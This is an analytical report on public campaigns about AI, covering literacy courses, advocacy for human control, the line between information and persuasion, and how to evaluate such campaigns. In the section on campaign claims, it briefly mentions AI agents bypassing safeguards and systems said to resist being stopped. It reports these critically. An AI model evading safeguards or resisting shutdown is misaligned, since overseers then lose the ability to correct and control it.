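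The "one million learners" in the publicity are therefore mostly students. They can take a three-hour online course, which colleges and universities have been able to offer since September 2026. According to Amii (2026), its network already includes 61 institutions with more than 900,000 students. The programme could come close to its target just by offering the course to students it can already reach, even if few of them finish it. An organiser copying the model should ask how many students finish the course.

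Amii scheduled the public course, Essentials for Canadians, for 4 December 2026. It will first run through community organisations in urban, rural and remote areas, whose feedback will shape a free online version in English and French. The course covers bias, misinformation and privacy as well as practical use, but the announcement sets no target for how many members of the public should take it.

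None of the three programmes gives much attention to which decisions should stay with people. The Finnish programme lists no chapter on the question, though its chapter on the impact of AI would be a natural place for it. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that literacy helps people "decide where AI belongs in their lives". That covers whether to use a chatbot, but not whether a benefits office should use AI to score its claimants. Sheffield comes closest, because the webtoon that inspired its campaign was about how the public should take part in decisions on AI but mostly doesn't, though Sheffield doesn't list decisions to reserve for people either.

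### Learning to use AI or learning to question it

In June 2025 the British government announced £187 million for digital skills and AI education. In an open letter, 70 signatories welcomed the money but objected that the programme was for students and workers. *Critical AI literacy for all* (Davies, 2025) sets out their case for also reaching parents, older people, voluntary groups and marginalised communities. In the letter, "critical AI literacy" covers technical skill, the social and environmental effects of AI, and the forces that shape it. The signatories wanted teaching material independent of individual companies, and cited a survey in which fewer than 25% of people felt that decisions about AI reflected their views and values.

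The American research institute Data & Society argues in *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) that "AI literacy" makes individuals responsible for problems they can't solve alone. A worker who can't find a job may hear that she should have taken a course, although employers never specified which skills they wanted. The institute's alternative, "AI Civics", would teach people how to influence a school's purchasing, a workplace agreement or a planning decision about a data centre. The institute plans to develop free material with libraries and other local partners until 2029.

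Supporters of practical courses can reply that people lack skill and that many ask for training. In a McKinsey survey quoted by HCAMag, 48% of employees said that formal training from their employer would do most to increase their daily use of AI. In the Washington AI Network poll, 28% of Americans had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medicine in the past week, but only 15% always check AI answers against another source. Someone about to change her dose needs to know how to check it today, and a lesson on the power of technology companies won't teach her how. A third of the poll's respondents had never used a chatbot, and people may find it hard to criticise something they have never tried.

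Both sides rely on people who were likely to agree with them. Employees asked about using AI at work will naturally mention training. Data & Society drew its evidence partly from audiences at talks it held with the New York Public Library in autumn 2025, where many people wanted ways to take collective action. People who attend evening library talks about AI are probably more civic-minded than their neighbours.

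The Canadian course also covers risks and judgement, which shows that the criticism can go too far. But the critics are right about what is missing, because a claimant can learn to write an excellent prompt and still not know that she may ask for human review, or that the council could change the system's setting. Adding those two facts to a three-hour course would take perhaps ten minutes.

Critical courses need the same scrutiny. Data & Society wants to "build democratic power" over the institutions behind AI, which is a political aim, although many people share it. A public library that uses Data & Society's material should make sure residents who want the council to automate more can also learn to argue for that.

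### The campaigns for human control

Advocacy groups say much more than the official programmes about who should decide. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) contains 33 principles, which a coalition drew up in workshops and finalised in New Orleans in January. One is that AI-driven changes to work and society need democratic support, and that a company or government can't simply decree them. Others would ban legal personhood for AI, require an off-switch and make developers liable for harm. The declaration would also prohibit superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it.

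The supporters include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama, as well as trade unions and evangelical leaders. With such broad support, the declaration is hard to dismiss as the work of one party. Its general principles also help. For example, "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions" would allow a council either to automate parking fines or to decide against it.

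The institute promotes these ideas through an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, which has a budget of up to $8 million and runs in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*). That is probably close to the Canadian programme's whole budget in the same currency. After the American elections in November, the institute's head of US policy claimed that voters had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026) gives no figures to support this, and voters had many other reasons for their choices.

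Ekō, an online campaigning organisation, collects signatures for the declaration. Its *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) aims for the largest public campaign on AI in history and promises to deliver the result to lawmakers and company executives. ControlAI concentrates on politicians and also helps members of the public write to their representatives. Its *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence and reports briefings for more than 400 lawmakers in four countries, with support from over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada. The British supporters are fewer than one in ten members of the two houses of Parliament.

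The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, works through online video makers. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* calls for a global slowdown through international agreements and advertises creators with more than 300 million combined subscribers. This figure indicates the possible audience rather than support, because many people subscribe to several channels and subscribing to a science channel doesn't mean endorsing the campaign.

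Signature counts need similar care:

| Petition or letter | Published figure |
|---|---|
| Letter calling for a six-month pause, 2023 | More than 30,000 signatures, according to an agency report in Dawn |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | 134,015 on the website of the Future of Life Institute |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 | A goal of one million on *Pro Human Declaration*, a campaign page |

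None of these counts supports the Scripps News headline *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies* (2026). A journalist should find out who the millions are before repeating it. A lawmaker should also ask what people signed. The button on Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) reads "Sign The Declaration", but the short statement beside it is about human dignity, work and accountable companies. It doesn't mention prohibiting superintelligence, so someone could agree with the whole statement and still oppose the ban.

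The same page claims, without giving evidence, that some of the most powerful systems now in development are "explicitly designed to resist being stopped". Some AI agents have bypassed safeguards, as a British parliamentary committee reported, but a system that does this against its developer's wishes is a different problem from one designed to do it. Readers who discover the exaggeration may also doubt the well-supported statement that developers can't guarantee how their models will behave.

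Polls by campaign groups can also exaggerate agreement. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between opposing statements and preferred human control to speed by eight to one. Few people would choose speed if they had to give up control, so the result doesn't show how much delay they would accept for how much more control. The institute's 2025 poll comes closer to measuring that trade-off. There, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts, and 64% thought the danger of AI pursuing its goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to.

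Duarte and Kherroubi Garcia criticise the focus on human extinction for a different reason. They believe that marketing and lobbying have made it prominent, and that it crowds out harms people already suffer. They cite a 2023 British government survey that offered nine possible risks of AI to choose from. The list included loss of human control but not damage to the environment, so nobody could report being worried about the environment. The point about the survey is sound, but the origin of a worry doesn't show whether it is justified. Britain's AI Security Institute takes this one seriously, and a campaign can cover both extinction and the harms people already suffer.

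People who want faster AI development object that a ban would delay new medicines. Advocates of a ban can answer that extinction would do more harm, but that argument depends on how likely extinction is, and a petition can't establish that.

### When public information becomes persuasion

Governments often persuade people to do things such as wear seat belts, and few object because almost everyone shares the aim and the evidence is good. Telling a claimant to check a deadline on the official website is the same kind of persuasion. It becomes a problem when a government spends public money promoting one side of a political decision. Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the government had acted unconstitutionally by paying for a Yes campaign in the divorce referendum. An independent commission now explains what Irish referendums are about.

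Few countries hold referendums on AI, so the line is harder to see. A council that has bought a fraud-scoring system might publish any of these sentences:

| Sentence | Should public money pay for it? |
|---|---|
| "The strict setting catches 600 fraudsters and flags 990 honest people. The loose one catches 900 and flags 4,950." | Yes. It gives what each choice gains and costs. |
| "Please enclose your payslips, so that the caseworker can check your income." | Yes, if caseworkers do read them. |
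| "The loose setting catches 300 more fraudsters." | Not by itself. It is true but hides 3,960 more false positives. |
| "Our new system makes benefits fairer." | No. People disagree about what is fair. |
| "Ask your councillor to vote for the strict setting." | No, though an advocacy group may pay for it. |

The third sentence would pass any fact check, so checking the facts isn't enough.

Campaigns that aim to raise trust in AI come close to promotion. Amii's programme is part of a national strategy for prosperity through AI, and its chief executive hopes that Canadians will navigate the digital world "with confidence and trust". A strict critic would call that promotion. A supporter could answer that the course also teaches risks, and that people who are too afraid of a useful tool miss its benefits. The programme's criteria for success would help to settle the question. A student who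 completes the course and sensibly decides not to use AI for her essays is a success for an information campaign but a failure for a promotional one.

Governments can also end up campaigning for strict rules on AI. In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. The institute said the partnership would produce training for crisis counsellors and a statewide form for reporting harm from AI companions. Regulators collect reports of side effects from medicines in much the same way. Such reports can reveal a danger early, but they can't show how common the harm is without the number of users, and they leave out anyone the product helped. If the state publishes only the number of reports, it will be advocating on the institute's behalf.

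Several safeguards are cheap:

- name everyone who paid for the campaign, wrote it or approved it;
- give the final say on the text to a body outside the ministry that promotes the AI industry;
- have informed people on opposing sides read the draft, and publish the objections that the organiser rejected;
- stop any advertising on a disputed decision shortly before the vote on it.

An organiser can also test a draft for bias. Suppose 40 people read the text on the fraud score and then guess which setting its author prefers. If the text is neutral, about 20 should choose each setting. If 32 choose the loose setting, the draft probably favours it, and the organiser should find out which sentences gave readers that impression. The test will miss some bias, because a text can influence readers without their noticing.

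### The people campaigns miss

Education seems a better guide than age to who needs a campaign about AI, in both the Bryson Gillette poll and Pew's survey. Of the 15% who scored lowest on Bryson Gillette's test of what AI can do, 78% had no college degree and 36% were under 35. Among the best scorers, 47% were 55 or older. But Pew found that older Americans had heard less about AI. Age is therefore not a simple measure of need, although organisers often assume that older people know least about AI.

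The lowest scorers mostly get their information about AI from social media and traditional news. They trust AI company executives and engineers as much as they trust university researchers, and 29% had never used AI tools. A long text on a university website will probably miss most of them. Scotland's free course, Living with AI, uses language suited to the country's average reading age. Duarte's organisation helped to make the course, so her praise for it isn't independent. A short video or an item on local television might reach people who wouldn't start any course.

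About 40% of Elements of AI participants are women, a higher share than technology courses usually attract. A quarter of participants are over 45, compared with about half of the EU population, so the course still reaches younger people more easily. People who have never been confident using a computer are unlikely to use one to learn about AI, which is a good reason for libraries to have staff who can sit down with them.

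Translation helps only if somebody keeps it up to date. Elements of AI is available in every official EU language, but its Austrian edition has lost its national partner and directs people to the German one. Canada promises English and French, which leaves out people who read only an Indigenous language or the language of the country they came from. An organiser with little money could translate the page that explains how to ask for human review and leave background material, such as the history of neural networks, in English.

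Disability gets the least attention. The Sheffield and Canadian announcements mention no sign language, audio or easy-read versions. A webtoon suits many people who dislike long texts, but blind people can't follow it with a screen reader unless somebody adds a written description, and they can't read a poster at a bus stop. Radio would reach them, while deaf people would need captions. Disabled people are also more likely than most to depend on benefits, so a campaign about a benefits system misses part of its main audience if it overlooks them.

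The most useful place to inform the claimant may be the letter that says her payment has stopped. It reaches everyone the decision affects, including people who have never heard of a chatbot, and it arrives when they need the information. The letter could state in two plain sentences that software flagged the claim and that she can ask a person to review it. It should also give a telephone number that somebody answers and the address of an advice centre independent of the office.

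## Measuring whether the campaign worked

A benefits office that adds two sentences about AI to its letters will know how many letters it posted, but not how many claimants understood the sentences or whether anyone got rent money back because of them. Organisers who use posters, videos or courses can also easily count views, clicks and sign-ups, but someone who watched a whole video about chatbots may still think that chatbots look up every answer in a database.

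Such counts do help an organiser see where a campaign lost people. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence*, by Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, describes a free online course they ran from Cyprus in 2025. Of the 343 people who registered, 169 finished, and attendance at the live sessions fell from 167 in the first unit to 56 in the last. A shorter course might therefore keep more people, but the figures don't measure what the 169 finishers learned.

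### Four outcomes

A campaign on the limits of AI and on which decisions should stay with people can aim at four outcomes. For each one, evaluators may be tempted to measure a substitute that is easier to measure.

| Outcome | Better measure | Tempting substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Tested knowledge | How many people know that a claimant can ask for human review | How many feel better informed |
| Calibrated trust | How often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Average trust in AI |
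| Behaviour | How many open the official page before they rely on a date | How many say they would check |
| Taking part in public decisions | How many residents, and which ones, answer a consultation on the fraud score | How many feel able to give their opinion |

The knowledge test can reuse the true-or-false statements from the pre-campaign survey, or borrow questions from an established test, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the right answer to a question changes between two surveys, the organiser should mark each survey by the answer that was right at the time. Self-ratings can't replace the test. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

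When measuring behaviour, it helps to separate doubting an answer, checking it and using it, as *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) does when it compares earlier experiments. In a survey only about doubt, a claimant would count as a success even if she doubted the date a chatbot gave her, didn't check it and sent her form in on that date anyway.

The benefits office's own records can show whether more people ask for human review. In the earlier example, about 131 families got their money because a third of the wrongly flagged claimants appealed. If a campaign raised that share to half, about 196 families would get their money. The office should also count how many reviews change the result and how long people wait, because if requests double and the number of reviewers stays the same, the only effect may be a longer queue.

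Participation in public decisions is the hardest outcome to attribute to a campaign. An organiser can count consultation responses, questions to councillors and applications to join a citizens' assembly, and check whether any came from benefit claimants. An information campaign should count responses for and against the fraud score equally, because counting only those from residents who want stricter limits would measure its success as advocacy.

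### Scoring calibrated trust

An evaluator has to show people both right and wrong AI answers to find out whether they rely on AI only when it is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured this and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence don't necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

In a hypothetical test, an evaluator shows people 200 chatbot answers about benefits, 100 right and 100 wrong, and asks whether they would act on each one.

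| Result | No leaflet | Leaflet A | Leaflet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | 50 | 65 | 70 |
| Good decisions, out of 200 | 130 | 130 | 150 |
| Average trust in AI, out of 5 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Leaflet A lowers trust the most, but its readers judge answers no better than people who saw no leaflet, because they reject 15 more wrong answers and also 15 more right ones. Leaflet B lowers trust less but improves judgement, because its readers reject more wrong answers and still accept as many right ones. If the aim was to make people careful, an evaluator who measured only trust would wrongly choose Leaflet A.

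Leaflet A could even do harm outside the test. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, people without a leaflet make good decisions in

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 78.5%

of cases, but readers of leaflet A in only 65%. This assumes that rejecting a right answer is always a mistake. If the reader rejects it by looking up the date on the official page, she loses two minutes and still gets the date right. The test should therefore offer "check it first" as a third choice and let people do so.

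*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) reports a small experiment in Estonia with a result similar to leaflet A's. Thirty-six pupils in their last year of school were randomly assigned to read either a short description of ChatGPT or a longer text that also covered how it works, its limits and how to use it well. The pupils then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight maths puzzles, half of them wrong. Those who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%, a statistically significant difference. They felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely.

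Thirty-six pupils are too few to establish whether reading a text reduces over-reliance, and Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short one did. Their study is still a good model for an evaluation because it didn't rely on a questionnaire alone, which would have made the longer text look like a success.

A more precise score takes account of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. Someone who accepts a right answer may simply have known it already. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore asked people to answer, showed them the AI's answer and let them change their minds. Many then calculated two shares:

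- of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right, how often she switched to the AI's answer;
- of the cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong, how often she kept her own.

People seldom write down their own answer before they ask a chatbot, so this method may make them think harder than usual. Most of the experiments used members of the public or paid online workers, often on tasks that had little to do with their lives. A campaign for claimants should use questions that claimants really ask.

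The final result of a task can also mislead. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for a quiz. In 66 of them, the student followed correct guidance from the AI but still got the answer wrong. An evaluator who saw only the wrong answers might have blamed over-reliance on bad advice.

### Finding a fair comparison

Surveying people before and after a campaign is the cheapest and weakest design, because other events in between, such as a scandal or the release of a much better chatbot, can also change their answers. Fan and colleagues found that trust fell among people who took their tutorial, but it also fell among people who only watched a video. Without that comparison group, they might have attributed the fall to the tutorial.

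Comparing similar areas is better than measuring change only where the campaign ran. An organiser could run the campaign in some towns and survey both those towns and others with a similar mix of ages, education and earlier test scores. If correct answers rise from 50% to 58% in the campaign towns and from 50% to 55% in the others, the best estimate of the effect is 3 percentage points, not 8. But the towns may differ in a way that nobody measured. For example, a council that volunteers for the campaign may also have unusually active librarians.

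Drawing lots to decide which towns get the campaign is the strongest design, because with enough towns the two groups should be alike in everything else. If politicians don't want to leave any town out, the organiser can run the campaign in every town and draw lots for when it starts, using the towns still waiting as the comparison. But once the last town has started, there are no towns left to compare with, so the organiser can't tell how long the effect lasts.

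In all these designs, people in the comparison towns may see the campaign online. The measured difference would then be smaller than the true effect. Bus stop ads and letters are easier to keep to one area than a video on social media.

### How many people to survey

Surveys often miss the effect of a campaign because most people in the area never saw it. Suppose 30% of an area's residents see the campaign, and it raises correct answers among them from 50% to 60%. The area as a whole then moves by

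0.30 × 10 = 3 percentage points,

from 50% to 53%. For a comparison of two equally large groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers without and with the campaign. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (5% significance).

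| Share who see the campaign | Change in the whole area | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points | About 385 |
| 90% | 9 points | About 480 |
| 30% | 3 points | About 4,350 |
| 11% | 1.1 points | About 32,400 |

These numbers apply if the organiser assigns people to the groups one by one. Assigning whole towns requires more people, because residents of the same town read the same local news and tend to give similar answers. The organiser has to multiply the sample by

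1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between towns. With 100 people per town and ρ = 0.01, the factor is 1.99. Each group then needs about 8,660 people in 87 towns. At €10 per interview, the two groups would cost about €173,000.

Surveying more people in fewer towns doesn't solve the problem. With ten towns in each group and ρ = 0.01, even an unlimited number of interviews would give no more precision than 1,000 independent ones, far below the 4,350 needed. Earlier test scores from the same towns can reduce the requirement, but this method can't measure a 3-point change from a campaign in only three cities, the size of a typical pilot.

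A small campaign could evaluate its letters instead. The benefits office could send the new letter to a random half of flagged claimants and the old letter to the rest, then use its own records to count how many in each group request a review. Almost everybody in the first group would receive the message, so a few hundred people per group could be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point rise in requests. This would measure the effect of the letter but not of the posters.

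People who remember a poster about AI were probably more interested in AI to begin with. Comparing them with people who don't remember the campaign seems to avoid the problem of low coverage, but any difference between the groups may come from that earlier interest rather than from the campaign.

### What health campaigns achieved

Health campaigns have tried for decades to change what the public knows and does, so they give the best idea of what to expect from campaigns about AI. *Proactive prevention*, an article on preventing chronic disease, concludes that health campaigns generally raise knowledge but affect health behaviour inconsistently. The evidence is better for tobacco, exercise and diet than for alcohol or obesity, and results vary even within a single topic.

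Anti-smoking campaigns are among the successes. *Impact of Tobacco Control Interventions on Smoking Initiation, Cessation, and Prevalence* reports that most studies of young people found 20% to 40% lower odds of starting to smoke. If 20 in 100 teenagers would otherwise have started, 13 to 17 would start at these lower odds. The results for adults were less consistent.

Changes in diet can be modest even after heavy advertising. Australia ran intensive television advertising for fruit and vegetables between 1992 and 1994. According to *CVD Prevention Through Policy*, adults' daily intake rose from 1.5 to 1.7 servings of fruit and from 2.6 to 3.1 servings of vegetables. The whole increase came in the first year, and intake then held steady while the campaign continued. The figures come from yearly surveys, so other influences may explain part of the rise.

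*The impact of mass-media campaigns on physical activity*, a summary of earlier reviews, found more promising results when exercise campaigns were part of a wider programme. Campaigns that asked for something specific, such as walking, also did better than others. This suggests that in an AI campaign, "check the deadline on the office's website" would work better than "be careful with AI", and a poster backed by an advice centre would work better than a poster alone.

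Few evaluations last long enough to show how fast a campaign's effect fades. Stroke campaigns, which teach people to recognise symptoms and call for help, are perhaps the closest parallel to a campaign about AI mistakes. *Systematic review of mass media interventions designed to improve public recognition* includes six that were aimed only at the public. Two were evaluated with a comparison group, and none had results measured more than six months after it ended. *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe* describes a model based on an assumed 60% rise in activity after one month, 30% after a year and nothing two years later. The reviewers thought even the one-year figure might be optimistic. These figures are a modeller's assumptions, but an organiser should plan to repeat the message and to survey people again after six and twelve months.

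A campaign about AI may do worse than a health campaign because people often get no sign that they have made a mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants answered science, logic and probability questions, then discussed some of them with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. People who use a chatbot every day may therefore learn little about when to trust it, so a campaign can't count on experience to reinforce its message.

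The facts about AI also change faster than those about smoking, where a warning from 2010 is still correct. Someone who perfectly remembers a 2023 leaflet about what AI can't do is now wrong about much of it. But a campaign about AI can put its message on the screen just when someone needs it, while an advertisement about vegetables seldom reaches people at dinner. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters most.

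### What AI campaigns have published

As of early December 2026, no public awareness campaign about AI appears to have published an evaluation with a control group. The most detailed evaluation of a public programme is Cunningham (2026), *Demystifying AI*, which covers events at 15 British science centres and museums. The events reached 70,021 people in four months, against a goal of up to 50,000, and visitors spent an average of 25 minutes at an activity.

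Afterwards, 75% of respondents said they better understood what AI is and isn't good at, 65% felt able to question it, and about 70% felt confident that they could contribute their ideas about AI. All three figures are self-ratings. Nine centres also asked whether people felt more confident about when to trust AI. This question comes close to measuring calibrated trust, but visitors can become more confident without getting better at judging when to trust AI.

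Three centres asked visitors about the benefits of AI before and after their events. According to the Association for Science and Discovery Centres' *Over 70,000 people explore artificial intelligence through national ‘Demystifying AI’ programme* (2026), the share who did not see a benefit for the public or for their own family or community fell from 32% to 11%. The association attributes the fall to the events, which is plausible, but there was no comparison group, and people who enjoyed an event may have been more willing to fill in a card at the end. One centre supplied 1,495 of the 1,901 answers collected beforehand, so the 32% mostly reflects the views of its visitors.

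The choice of question matters more than these statistical problems. A visitor may come to see more benefit in AI, as the organisers hoped, without getting better at recognising a wrong answer. Trusting News' *AI literacy content builds trust and engagement across audiences* similarly reports whether readers found newsrooms' material on AI useful and trusted the newsroom more afterwards. These results are useful to a newspaper, but they measure the benefit to the sponsor.

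In the Cypriot course, students' ratings of their own AI literacy rose from 3.78 to 4.06 out of 5. Kasinidou and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings may not reflect real skill and that their students were probably keen from the start. The campaign in Sheffield has not yet published results. The stated aim of Sheffield Digital's podcast *Talking AI* is to change conversations and raise awareness. To measure that, an organiser would have to choose something to count, such as how many people discussed AI with a neighbour in the past month.

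Schools provide better evidence that teaching can change behaviour. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who hadn't. Two days later, all of them solved science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested questions to ask it, some of which left out important information. After using one of these incomplete questions, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils also solved the problems slightly better. Pupils' ratings of their own skills did not reliably predict either result.

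Which classes attended depended on the timetable rather than random assignment, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. Two days is also a short time. But the researchers observed what pupils did, and a campaign could do the same at a library or bus station with a tablet and five questions.

British organisers can get a free national baseline from a yearly survey of adults that DSIT, the British science ministry, has started. In it, 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate. Organisers can compare a change in one city with the national trend in that worry, but the survey can't show whether worried people check the information AI gives them.

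### Signs of failure

An organiser should look for these results from the first survey onwards:

- People reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones, as the readers of leaflet A did.
- People become more confident, but their test scores stay the same.
- The average improves while the gap between groups widens.
- People give an answer that was correct when the leaflet came out but no longer is.
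- More people ask for human review, but reviewers don't correct more mistakes.
- People like AI more, or less, and nothing else changes.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that training people to spot AI-generated pictures often makes them more suspicious of real photographs too. The paper's own short course, taught by experts, improved intelligence analysts' accuracy on real images, so this problem is avoidable. A test containing only fakes would miss the problem, because someone who called every picture fake would get full marks.

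The average score can rise while the gap between graduates and other people widens. If correct answers rise from 60% to 75% among graduates and from 40% to 45% among an equal number of non-graduates, the average rises by 10 points, but the gap grows from 20 points to 30. Voluntary courses are especially likely to widen the gap. About 96% of those who finished the Cypriot course had a university degree, and most had a master's. An organiser should therefore survey enough people without degrees to report their results separately.

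Outdated content is the easiest failure to prevent. Someone can check each month how many of the campaign's statements have passed their expiry date and how many people still open the pages that contain them.

It also helps to decide before the launch how to respond to a bad result. For example, the organiser could commit to withdrawing a leaflet if its readers accept at least five percentage points fewer of an AI's right answers and reject no more of its wrong ones. Publishing that rule in advance makes it harder for the organiser to announce the number of views instead of the bad result.
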